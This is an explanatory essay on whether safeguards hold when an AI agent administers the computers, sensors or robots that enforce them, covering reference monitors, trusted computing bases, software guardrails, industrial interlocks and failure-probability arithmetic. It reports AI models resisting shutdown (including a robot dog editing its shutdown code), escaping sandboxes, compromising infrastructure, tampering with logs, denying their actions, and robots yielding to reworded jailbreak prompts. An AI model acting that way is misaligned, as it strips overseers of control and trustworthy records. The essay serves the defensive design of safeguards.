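# Can safeguards hold when an AI controls the hardware that enforces them?

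## Background: what it means for an AI to control its own safeguards

A safeguard is any mechanism that people install to keep a system's actions within set limits or to stop the system. AI systems now operate some of the equipment that safeguards protect, and some also administer the computers that safeguards run on. An AI that does both has some control over the mechanism meant to limit it.

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) runs the computers that set temperatures, open valves and schedule batches. A second computer reads the reactor temperature and cuts the heating above 180 °C. The managers see this second computer as their protection against the agent's mistakes. But the agent already installs updates on every other machine at the site, so it was given the second computer's administrator password to update that one too.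 With the password, the agent can raise the limit, switch the program off or close the operators' accounts, so the second computer constrains the agent only as long as the agent doesn't interfere with it.

AI systems already fill both roles in this case, managing access controls and operating equipment. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for deciding which of an agent's actions may go ahead, lists modifying cloud infrastructure, managing credentials and altering access controls among agents' tasks. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for isolating dangerous models, includes industrial equipment among the devices that a model may operate. One agent can easily end up with both roles because that is convenient, without anyone deciding that it should control the mechanism for stopping it.

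### Enforcement points and the reference monitor

An enforcement point is the component that blocks or permits an action. In the plant, it is the program on the stop computer together with the relay that cuts the heating. The written procedure that specifies 180 °C is not an enforcement point, and neither is an alarm on the operators' screen, since the heating stays on while the alarm sounds. Designers of AI agents use the term the same way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives an agent two enforcement points, a "consent gate" and an "action firewall". Both are fixed checks rather than trained networks, and their rules change only with explicit approval.

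The classic account of what makes an enforcement point dependable is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which James Anderson and a panel of specialists wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a "malicious user" who already had legitimate access and could write a program that altered the operating system and suspended its controls. An AI agent working on a plant's computers is in much the same position as that user.

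Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. When a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorised uses. One can picture the list as a table, the access matrix *M*, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, a device, another program). Subject *s* may perform operation *r* on object *o* only if *r* appears in the cell *M*(*s*, *o*). The plant agent's row might contain "write" under the heater's set-point and nothing under the stop computer's settings.

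The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. Anderson, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), spells out that this covers alteration by program and alteration by hand.
- Programs must never be able to go around it. Anderson applied this to the operating system as well as to users' programs: if the check does not apply to some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
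- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The Honeywell 635, a computer of the period, shows how a weak design fails the requirements. As Anderson described it, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so they could get past the check. The operating system could not itself qualify as the checking mechanism, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it.

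The stop computer in the plant fails more simply. The access matrix and the program that consults it are both data on the machine. Anyone allowed to write to the matrix can add any other permission, which is roughly what it means to be an administrator. Because the agent has the administrator password, the stop computer fails the tamper-proof requirement even if its software has no flaws.

Anderson also made clear that the reference monitor assumes, rather than ensures, that the system has correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. These assumptions were reasonable for an Air Force computer room in 1972, but they are much less so when the user is an AI that may drive a robot or send instructions to the maintenance staff.

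### The trusted computing base

Few real systems have a checking mechanism as small as Anderson wanted, so the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, adopted a broader term, the *trusted computing base (TCB)*. The TCB includes all the hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and software on which protection depends, which can mean the entire computer. Designers should draw its boundary so that anything outside it can misbehave without weakening the protection. NIST, the US standards institute, still defines the term in nearly the same way in its glossary, as the totality of mechanisms that enforce a security policy.

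The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that people have to rely on a component, whether or not it deserves it. For a physical safeguard, it makes sense to apply the word to everything that must work correctly for the safeguard to hold. For the plant's stop, that includes the temperature sensor and its cable, the processor, the operating system, the stored limit, the accounts and passwords, the relay, and the people who maintain all this. Such lists are usually longer than the safeguard's owners expect.

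Published designs for containing AI agents differ in which components they trust. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and the software that supervises it in separate, hardware-isolated virtual machines. Its trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the platform firmware and the whole supervising machine, including the operating-system kernel, policy checks and audit service. It does not consider physical attacks. Mickens and colleagues include physical fail-safes and the detector that looks for misbehaviour in their trusted base, but they trust the human administrators only in part and require them to vote on important decisions. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a scheme in which an agent must justify each high-stakes change before it happens, treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that nobody has compromised the layer that checks the justifications.

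That last assumption is normal in security research, because every design has to assume something. But it is no longer safe once the agent administers the layer in question. The Orange Book says that no system is truly secure if its protective mechanisms are open to unauthorised modification. When the plant agent logs in with a valid password and changes the limit, the operating system treats the change as authorised, so the Orange Book's condition doesn't cover it.

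The security of a trusted computing base depends on who wrote and maintains it, as well as on what it includes. Anderson warned that whoever writes or maintains the underlying software could leave a hidden way in, a "trap door", and wanted vetted people to write the security functions in a controlled environment. By the same reasoning, an AI that wrote the stop program has had a form of access to it since before the plant switched it on.

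### Four kinds of access

How far an AI can affect a safeguard depends on the access it has, and four kinds matter.

Ordinary access means the AI can only send requests through the interfaces people gave it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes data-centre agents of this kind, which monitor conditions and propose actions within defined limits but do not carry them out alone. Administrative access means the AI can change software, settings, accounts or firmware on a machine. Physical access means it can touch or alter equipment, through a robot body or another actuator. Access through people means it can get humans to act for it by persuading, deceiving or instructing them. The examples below are illustrative.

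| Access | Robot | Plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The AI requests a speed, and a separate motion controller refuses anything above the limit | The AI requests a new furnace temperature within a fixed band | The AI proposes moving a computing job, and a scheduler accepts or rejects the move |
| Administrative | The AI can replace the motion controller's firmware | The AI holds the password to the stop computer | The AI manages the accounts on the servers that monitor it |
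| Physical | The robot's arm can reach its own power connector | The AI drives a maintenance robot that can open the control cabinet | The AI drives a machine that swaps servers and cables |
| Through people | The AI tells a worker that it is safe to reset a stop | The AI issues a work order to take a sensor out of service | The AI files a ticket asking a technician to reconnect a cable |

These categories apply to each component separately, not to an AI as a whole. The plant agent has ordinary access to the heater, administrative access to the stop computer, and no physical access to the relay unless it has been given a robot. One kind of access can also lead to another. Anderson observed that restricting a user to a limited set of commands reduces the threat but doesn't eliminate it, because the user can still probe for design flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues cite later cases in which agents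 exploited bugs and misconfigurations to escape from containers and virtual machines, two common ways of confining software. They propose putting supervision outside anything the agent could take over.

Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, an essay from the company's security response centre, bluntly summarises the three stronger kinds of access. If an attacker can alter the operating system, or has unrestricted physical access, "it's not your computer anymore". According to the essay, an untrustworthy administrator can negate every other protective measure and then hide the traces. It also warns that attackers turn to the person at the console as technical defences improve. Eight years after the essay first appeared, Jesper Johansson's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 2* found that the first three laws, which include the ones on operating systems and physical access,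 had held up well. The essay's attackers are human, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that. Mickens and colleagues expect a model to try to manipulate people too, so they want regular hardware inspections in case it has persuaded technicians to weaken its confinement or install extra equipment.

### Random failure and deliberate circumvention

Much of safety engineering developed to deal with random failures, such as parts wearing out, sensors drifting and operators pressing the wrong button. Duplication works well against such failures. If two cut-off devices each fail on one demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

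Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the two devices fail independently. If one password opens both, an agent that sets out to disable them can disable both at the moment the plant needs them. One in 10,000 is still a fair estimate of the chance that worn relays cause both to fail, but it doesn't account for what the agent can do.

Early computer security had the same problem. Anderson complained that manufacturers had assumed a benign environment and so built controls to contain accidents and errors. Two decades later, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described the designer's opponent as a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted it with Murphy's computer, where things merely go wrong. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explained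 the difference as random faults versus an intelligent adversary who repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank whose cash machines could check PINs even when the central computers were busy. A criminal with access to a card-encoding machine found a way to draw money from other customers' accounts using his own PIN, and he taught the method to others. PINs no longer protected accounts, and the bank had to move to fully online checking. Accidents such as scratched cards and power cuts would almost never have produced such a withdrawal.

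Anderson pointed out that a team's failed attempt to break into a system shows only that the system's security is unknown. Similarly, ten years of passed monthly tests are good evidence about wear on a stop, but very little evidence about tampering by an agent that could disable the stop between tests and leave it working on test days.

The two fields overlap. In the slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses, and she counts intentional losses as well as inadvertent ones. Each safeguard should be judged by the assumption behind it, whichever profession designed it. A reliability figure calculated for random faults does not apply to an AI that can choose where and when to act.

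### Whether the AI can remove a safeguard, and whether it would

An AI can target a weak point in its safeguards without malice. An agent told to maximise output may find that the stop computer causes most of the lost hours, and that a higher limit would save them. Whether a real agent would then change the limit is a question about its training and behaviour, separate from whether passwords, wiring and people would prevent it. Arguments about AI safeguards often treat evidence about one question as evidence about the other. But an agent's long record of good behaviour does not show that a lock it never tried is strong, nor does finding a weak lock show that the agent will try it.

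The two questions also call for different evidence. Engineers can check who holds a password or where a cable runs. To find out what a model would do, they have to observe it in situations that may differ from the one that matters. In some tests, models have interfered with stop mechanisms. Anderson chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid futile arguments about why someone might attack. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system's design should treat the agent as potentially malicious, because training a model to behave well lowers the risk but gives no deterministic guarantee.

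If an AI has full administrative access, it can change everything that restrains it, and the only protection left is its willingness not to. Microsoft's sixth law of security is that "a computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy". Microsoft advises employers to check an administrator's references and background, but there is no settled equivalent for an AI model.

### Which parts can stay out of reach

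If an AI controls every part of the system that enforces its safeguards, nothing external constrains it. This follows logically, so it holds for any AI and any hardware. Adding more checks does not help if the AI controls those too.

Let *T* be the trusted computing base of a safeguard, and let *A* be everything the AI can alter, directly or through a machine or person, in a way that could defeat the safeguard. The safeguard is out of the AI's reach only if *A* and *T* have no member in common. One shared component can be enough to defeat it, because the safeguard by definition depends on every member of *T*. If there are several safeguards, with trusted computing bases *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, an external constraint remains as long as at least one of these bases does not overlap with *A*. Two safeguards that rely on the same password or technician may therefore provide no more protection than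 one.

*A* can also grow. An administrator's account may hold credentials for other machines, and a convincing work order can get a locked cabinet opened. The relevant set is therefore everything the AI could come to control through a series of steps, which is larger and harder to list than what it controls today.

In the plant, the obvious first step is to take the password away from the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the general rule, known as least privilege, that an agent should have only the permissions its current task requires and that any increase should need explicit authorisation. A person would then install the stop computer's updates. But if the temperature reading still travels through control computers that the agent runs, the stop computer depends on the agent for information about the reactor. The plant would need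 a separate sensor and cable, as well as a rule for what the person who now holds the password does when the agent asks for a higher limit.

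## Software guardrails on a machine the AI operates

A software guardrail is a safeguard enforced by a program or an AI model. The program on the plant's stop computer is one. The managers would probably also want a model trained to refuse dangerous orders, a written rule about the reactor, a filter on commands, a list of permissions, an isolated environment for the agent's programs, a log, and a command that ends the agent's session. Each of these runs on a computer where at least one account can change it.

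### Trained refusals

A model refuses a request because its developer trained it to. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the model refuses wherever it runs. If a company uses the model over the internet, the weights are on the developer's servers and only the developer can retrain them. But some models run on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that needs no internet connection and adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data. Whoever administers the robot's computer could replace such a model with one that never refuses.

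Refusals are also less dependable in robots than in chatbots. Robocurve, which publishes a robot-safety benchmark called RoboHarm, gave three models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If every model attempted every task equally often, each had 20 trials per task, so that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. These counts measure willingness rather than harm, because a robot that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task.

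A model also has to notice a danger before it can refuse. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded safely to the written versions. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Still, a model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that it will operate machinery safely.

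People can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and his colleagues had only ordinary access, through text prompts. The robots rejected plainly malicious commands but complied once the researchers reworded them. Developers have since made this harder. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well robotics systems resist such prompts. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Google's figure of 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model. If that means one attempt in 200 succeeds, and attempts are independent, someone who can keep trying has an even chance of success after about 140 attempts. Limiting attempts would help, as would Barez's proposal to add safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong.

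### Written instructions

Operators also limit a model by telling it the rules. The system prompt, which is the text the plant agent receives at the start of each session, might include "never heat the reactor above 180 °C". Operators usually keep this prompt in a settings file or database alongside the software that calls the model, and anyone who can edit it can change the rule. The prompt can't block an action by itself. The model reads it along with the rest of its input, and the temperature depends on whether the model follows the rule.

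Software guardrails on a machine the AI operates vary widely in how well they work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had a simple task in an environment that included a shutdown mechanism, and several models sometimes subverted the mechanism to finish the task. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown all affected the results. The researchers were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put their rules, than when it was in the user's message.

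According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an instruction in the user's message cut shutdown avoidance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but xAI's Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time. Newer models have replaced all three, but an instruction that works almost perfectly on one model may still do little on another. A company that changes models therefore has to test its instructions again.

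### Filters and permission systems

A filter is a separate check on what goes into a model or comes out of it. Some filters are fixed rules, such as a program that rejects any set-point above 180 °C. Others are models that decide whether to allow a request or a proposed action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions two model-based filters among the company's protections for customers: safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. A developer can run filters on its own servers, where a customer's agent has no account. If the plant installs a filter on the same computer as its agent, whoever administers that computer controls the filter.

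Filters check only what passes through them. Suppose the plant agent writes a script that adjusts valves overnight. A filter on the model's output may check the script when the agent saves it, but it won't check the commands the script sends later. To catch those, the plant also needs a filter between the script and the valves.

Permission systems apply the access matrix described earlier. One example is OpenShell, a program from the chip company Nvidia for running AI agents. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, the user writes a policy that lists the network addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or write. A program called the supervisor checks each outgoing connection against the policy and adds the necessary password to approved requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the password.

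The supervisor and the agent can run in separate containers, but in a conventional set-up they share a host computer whose software keeps the containers apart. The host's administrator can change the policy, the supervisor or the separation between the containers. Airlock's hardware isolation is meant to remove this dependence on the host.

Even a perfect permission system allows harmful combinations of permitted actions. The plant agent might have permission to open either of two valves, when opening both together would flood the reactor. To prevent this, the plant's engineers would have to foresee the combination and write a rule against it. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a policy does not establish the intent behind the actions it permits.

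### Sandboxes and logs

A sandbox is a computing environment, often a virtual computer, that isolates an agent's programs from everything else. Software on the host computer creates this isolation, and the host's administrator can remove it. Flaws in that software, or in any service the sandbox can contact, may also let an agent escape.

Both kinds of flaw matter more now that models are good at finding them. During training in May and June 2026, agents at OpenAI reached the internet and exchanged messages in environments where the company had enabled neither. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models started with ordinary access to tools inside their sandboxes and got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models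 and data. OpenAI is now building stronger sandboxes, along with network controls meant to prevent any one compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself.

A log records actions without blocking them, so it is not an enforcement point. It is often stored on the same machine as the agent, where an administrator can edit or delete it. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits following recent sandbox escapes found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal what they had done. To tamper with a log, an agent needs write access to it or control of the program that writes it. The owner then loses the evidence. The remedy is to write the log on a machine outside the agent's control and register each entry with an outside service, so that later changes can be detected.

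The agent's own account of events can't replace a log. In 62 of 100 simulated runs by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Logs are only useful as a safeguard if someone acts on them. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not see their significance. The company has since tied its monitoring to automatic alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be fast enough for a research computer, but it would be far too slow to stop a robot arm moving towards someone's head.

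### Stop commands and the robot dog

A software stop command tells an agent's program to end or a machine to halt. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a model. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the stop command can run there too. On a robot, the command usually passes through software on the robot's own computer, and anyone who can edit that software can disable the stop.

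In February 2026, Palisade Research set up an experiment, summarised in its *Technical Report*, in which a language model controlled a physical robot dog to patrol a room. The model saw through the robot's camera and issued movement commands. It could also edit the code that ran the robot. The researchers placed a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" in the room. When a person pressed it, the software was supposed to shut the robot down at its next action.

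Sometimes the model saw a person press the button and then acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown-related code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot behaved differently, since the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 7% to 65% and includes the simulated rate.

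The researchers also ran simulated trials in which they explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown. The model interfered less often, but it still interfered in some trials. Why models do this is disputed. According to a replication project published by BlueDot, Google DeepMind researchers attributed Palisade's earlier results to ambiguous instructions. Whatever the reason, the engineering fault was that the model had the access it needed to disable its own shutdown mechanism.

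Pressing the button sent a signal to a program, which controlled whether the robot stopped. The enforcement point was therefore software, although the button looked like a hardware safeguard. In the terms used earlier, the stop's trusted computing base *T* included the button, its connection and the shutdown code, and the set *A* of things the model could alter included that code. Because the model could interfere with the stop by changing the code, a bigger button or a sturdier cable would have made no difference.

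The delay before the next action also gave the model time to see the button press and respond. Hiding the button from the camera might have reduced the interference, but only by keeping the model uninformed. It would have been better to remove the model's permission to edit the shutdown code and to run that code under an account the model could not use. With only ordinary access, the model could have asked for the shutdown to be cancelled but could not have cancelled it itself. Better still, the button could cut power to the motors through a circuit that involves no software.

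### What software does better than a switch

Despite these weaknesses, a robot with no software guardrails would be more dangerous than one with them, because many hazards depend on what is happening around the machine. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A fixed limit on the arm's speed or angle cannot distinguish the two cases, but a model that recognises the hand might.

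Google DeepMind has built this kind of judgement into its robots. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a model that plans a robot's tasks and passes each step to a second model that controls movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. ER 2 also did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on two safety benchmarks, one for following physical constraints that people have given the model and one for detecting people nearby.

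Alongside it, DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests how well the planning model supervises the movement model. Parada lists three of the abilities it measures: refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person to intervene when the model is uncertain. The last is especially useful because a plain speed limit cannot recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help.

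DeepMind's timing tests show why such judgements cannot yet be the only safeguard. In a test of finding exactly when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time. In another test, it sorted video frames into five stages of a task's progress and was right 57.4% of the time. Neither test measures safety directly, but both involve skills a model needs to stop a robot at the right moment.

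Other developers' tests support the same conclusion. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge single actions in hazardous household settings and write long plans for dangerous chores. The best models recognised more than 90% of unsafe actions, but planning was harder. Google's Gemini-3-pro produced safe and successful plans 78% of the time, and every other model stayed below 65%. A filter that checks one step at a time could therefore do well in testing but still allow a plan that is dangerous as a whole.

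Google does not treat these models as safety equipment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates ER 2, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer model's card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

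Software is also easy to improve. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 little more than three months after Gemini Robotics 2, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents better safety as one of the new model's advances. A developer can add a newly discovered hazard to a filter and send the change to thousands of machines in a day, whereas changing a wired limit would require visiting each machine. However, the update channel becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an AI that runs the updates can weaken a guardrail as easily as a developer can strengthen it.

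The best evidence that ordinary guardrails reduce dangerous behaviour comes from a test OpenAI built after the July incident, which measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same kind of task as in the incident. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. If a model without these protections attacked its infrastructure in 100 of 1,000 runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave about one attack per 1,000 runs. At that rate, a company running a million such tasks would still expect about a thousand attacks.

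OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Its monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. None of these protections was running during the tests. The incident therefore suggests that companies leave guardrails off where they assume another barrier, in this case the sandbox, will hold. It is poor evidence that guardrails fail when companies use them.

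An engineer can't assume that several layers of safeguards will fail independently. ER 2 is built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash. If a filter watching the robot used the same base model, both might fail to recognise the same unfamiliar hazard. A fixed rule on speed or temperature is cruder, but it doesn't depend on a model recognising the hazard.

### Ordinary access and administrative access

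The table shows what each guardrail still does when the AI can only send requests, and when it administers the machine the guardrail runs on.

| Guardrail | Ordinary access | Administrative access |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Reduce dangerous actions, but unevenly across models and tasks | The AI can replace the model; until it does, its training still influences what it chooses |
| Written instructions | Influence the AI without blocking anything | The AI can rewrite them |
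| Filters | Block what they recognise, if the action passes through them | The AI can switch them off or route actions around them |
| Permission systems | Block forbidden actions unless the software has a flaw | The AI can grant itself permission |
| Sandboxes | Contain the AI unless the software has a flaw | The AI can open them |
| Logs | Preserve evidence for people to act on | The AI can alter them, apart from copies kept elsewhere |
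| Stop commands | Work if the AI cannot edit or block them | The AI can disable them |

When the agent has only ordinary access, fixed checks are the strongest of these guardrails. A program that rejects every set-point above 180 °C will reject them however persuasive the agent is. It still needs correct code and an accurate temperature reading, but unlike refusals and instructions, it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Refusals and instructions are useful mainly because they make the agent less likely to test the other layers.

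Keeping an AI limited to ordinary access is difficult. In the July incident, the models started inside sandboxes and eventually gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Quick security fixes, short-lived passwords and separate accounts for each machine make that kind of escalation harder.

When an AI agent has administrative access to a plant's computers, whether a guardrail holds depends on where it runs. An agent that controls every computer in the plant still can't change a filter on its developer's servers, and a developer that hosts the model can still cut it off. But if the agent has already left a program running on the plant's computers, that program may keep moving the valves after the developer disconnects the model. Disconnecting the model therefore protects the plant only if the equipment then goes to a safe state by itself.

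Taking the stop computer's password away from the plant agent restores the software limit only if the agent has no other way to change the computer's program. The engineers would need to check which accounts can change the program, which server supplies its updates and which system controls who can log in. If the agent maintains the login system for the whole site, it can create a new administrator for the stop computer without learning the old password.

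## Interlocks and separate safety controllers in industrial plants

Engineers in chemical plants, refineries and power stations dealt with unreliable control equipment long before AI agents had access to it. They usually install a second set of sensors, logic and valves that can stop a process whatever the first set is doing. In the hypothetical plant, this equipment would take over the stop computer's job, and the agent would have no account on it.

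### From sensor to valve

Suppose the reaction in the plant gives off heat, and a stirrer spreads the cooling through the mixture. If the agent adds more reactant while the stirrer isn't working, part of the mixture can overheat, react faster and overheat further. An interlock prevents this by keeping the feed valve shut unless the stirrer is working.

A sensor on the stirrer measures torque, the turning force on the shaft. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends measuring torque rather than speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still spins. The sensor sends its reading as an electric current of 4 to 20 milliamps. A broken wire carries no current, so it can be told apart from a low reading.

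The current goes to a relay, which closes a switch only while the torque is high enough. The switch is in the circuit that powers the feed valve. Power holds the valve open against a spring, so the spring shuts the valve if the switch opens or the power fails. Engineers call this design fail-safe because losing the signal or the power puts the equipment in its safe state.

The agent's command to open the valve has to pass through the same switch. If the stirrer has stopped, the command does nothing, whichever account the agent uses. The relay has no password and no software to update. To defeat it, the agent would need physical access to the relay or its wiring, or a person willing to tamper with them on its behalf.

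This is true only if the other parts are equally simple. Many newer sensors contain small computers that engineers can adjust remotely, so an agent that manages the plant's instruments has administrative access to the interlock through its sensor. HSE suggests using such sensors with a plain analogue output and no remote adjustment. It also advises caution with motor controls that contain programmable parts, and prefers a stop signal that acts directly on the final switch.

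HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock prevents a dangerous action until a condition is met, then releases by itself. A trip acts after a process has left its safe limits, for example by cutting the heating above 180 °C, and should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. Robot stop circuits use both.

Closing a valve or cutting power may not be enough to reach a safe state. A reaction that generates its own heat may also need emergency cooling or an injection of a chemical that stops it. Both depend on supplies such as water and electricity, which HSE counts as part of the safety system. If the agent runs the cooling-water pumps, the pumps belong to both the trusted computing base *T* and the set *A* of things the agent can alter, even though the agent cannot alter the relay.

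### A controller that watches the control system

A large plant may have hundreds of trips and interlocks. It usually runs them from a safety instrumented system (SIS), which consists of sensors, a controller that applies the logic, and valves or switches that carry out the controller's commands. SingCERT's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems* (2022), an advisory from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, lists emergency shutdown and emergency venting systems among its examples of an SIS.

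The plant also has a process control system, which the agent operates. It holds temperatures at their set-points, runs batches, and starts and stops pumps. Because it acts all the time, a fault in it tends to show quickly. The SIS may do nothing for years, during which a stuck valve looks like a working one. When the SIS does act, it has to override the process control system. *TRISIS Malware* (Dragos, 2017) explains that safety controllers usually drive equipment that makes it impossible for the normal control system to keep the process running.

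HSE's guidance says that engineers assessing risk should treat a control system's failure as a possible contributor to the start of a hazard, and should never count the system as protection against that hazard. They also may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The same rules would apply to an AI agent running the control system, so even an excellent record would not let the plant claim a lower failure rate. HSE wrote the guidance while parts of the main international standard were still drafts, but it already calls direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asks for a proper assessment of its risks.

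Because the SIS must work when the control system doesn't, HSE wants the two to be independent in their sensors, wiring, power, location, maintenance procedures and staff. Duplicating a part doesn't make it independent. The Triconex, a widely used safety controller from Schneider Electric, has three processors that vote on each decision, and it removes any processor that disagrees with the other two. Dragos notes that all three run the same logic. The vote therefore protects the plant from a faulty chip but not from a wrong program, since all three processors would run it and agree.

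A safety device that works differently from the control system gives better protection against a fault that could affect both. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring. The spring can't be adjusted through an account or a software update, so an agent that administers both the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) still can't change the pressure at which the valve opens.

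### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act, and the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it fails to. For systems that face a demand no more than once a year, engineers calculate an average PFD from how often dangerous faults occur and how often someone tests for them.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults per year, and let τ be the time between full tests, in years. If λτ is small, the chance that a hidden fault exists *t* years after a test is about λ*t*. This chance rises from zero just after a test to λτ just before the next one, so its average is

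PFD = λτ / 2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses illustrative figures to apply the formula to a valve. The valve averages 0.016 dangerous faults a year, and the plant tests it fully only during a shutdown every four years. Its PFD is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032, or about 1 in 31.

The plant can lower the PFD by moving the valve part of the way every three months. This finds faults such as a stuck valve, which account for 0.009 of the 0.016 faults a year, but not the remaining 0.007. The PFD becomes 0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2, or about 0.015. Even a partial test every hour would leave it at 0.014, because that much comes from faults a partial test can't find.

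If the sensor, logic and valve each have a small probability of failure on demand (PFD), the PFD of the whole trip is roughly the sum of the three PFDs. So a nearly perfect controller can't make up for a poor valve, and HSE notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. Auditing only an AI's access to the safety controller can therefore miss the part that matters most.

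IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same levels to the process industries. PR electronics, which makes equipment for such systems, tabulates the ranges:

| Level | Average PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
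|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 trip works on at least 99 of every 100 demands, on average. The level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so a controller with a SIL 3 certificate doesn't by itself make a trip SIL 3. HSE expects engineers to check the complete function.

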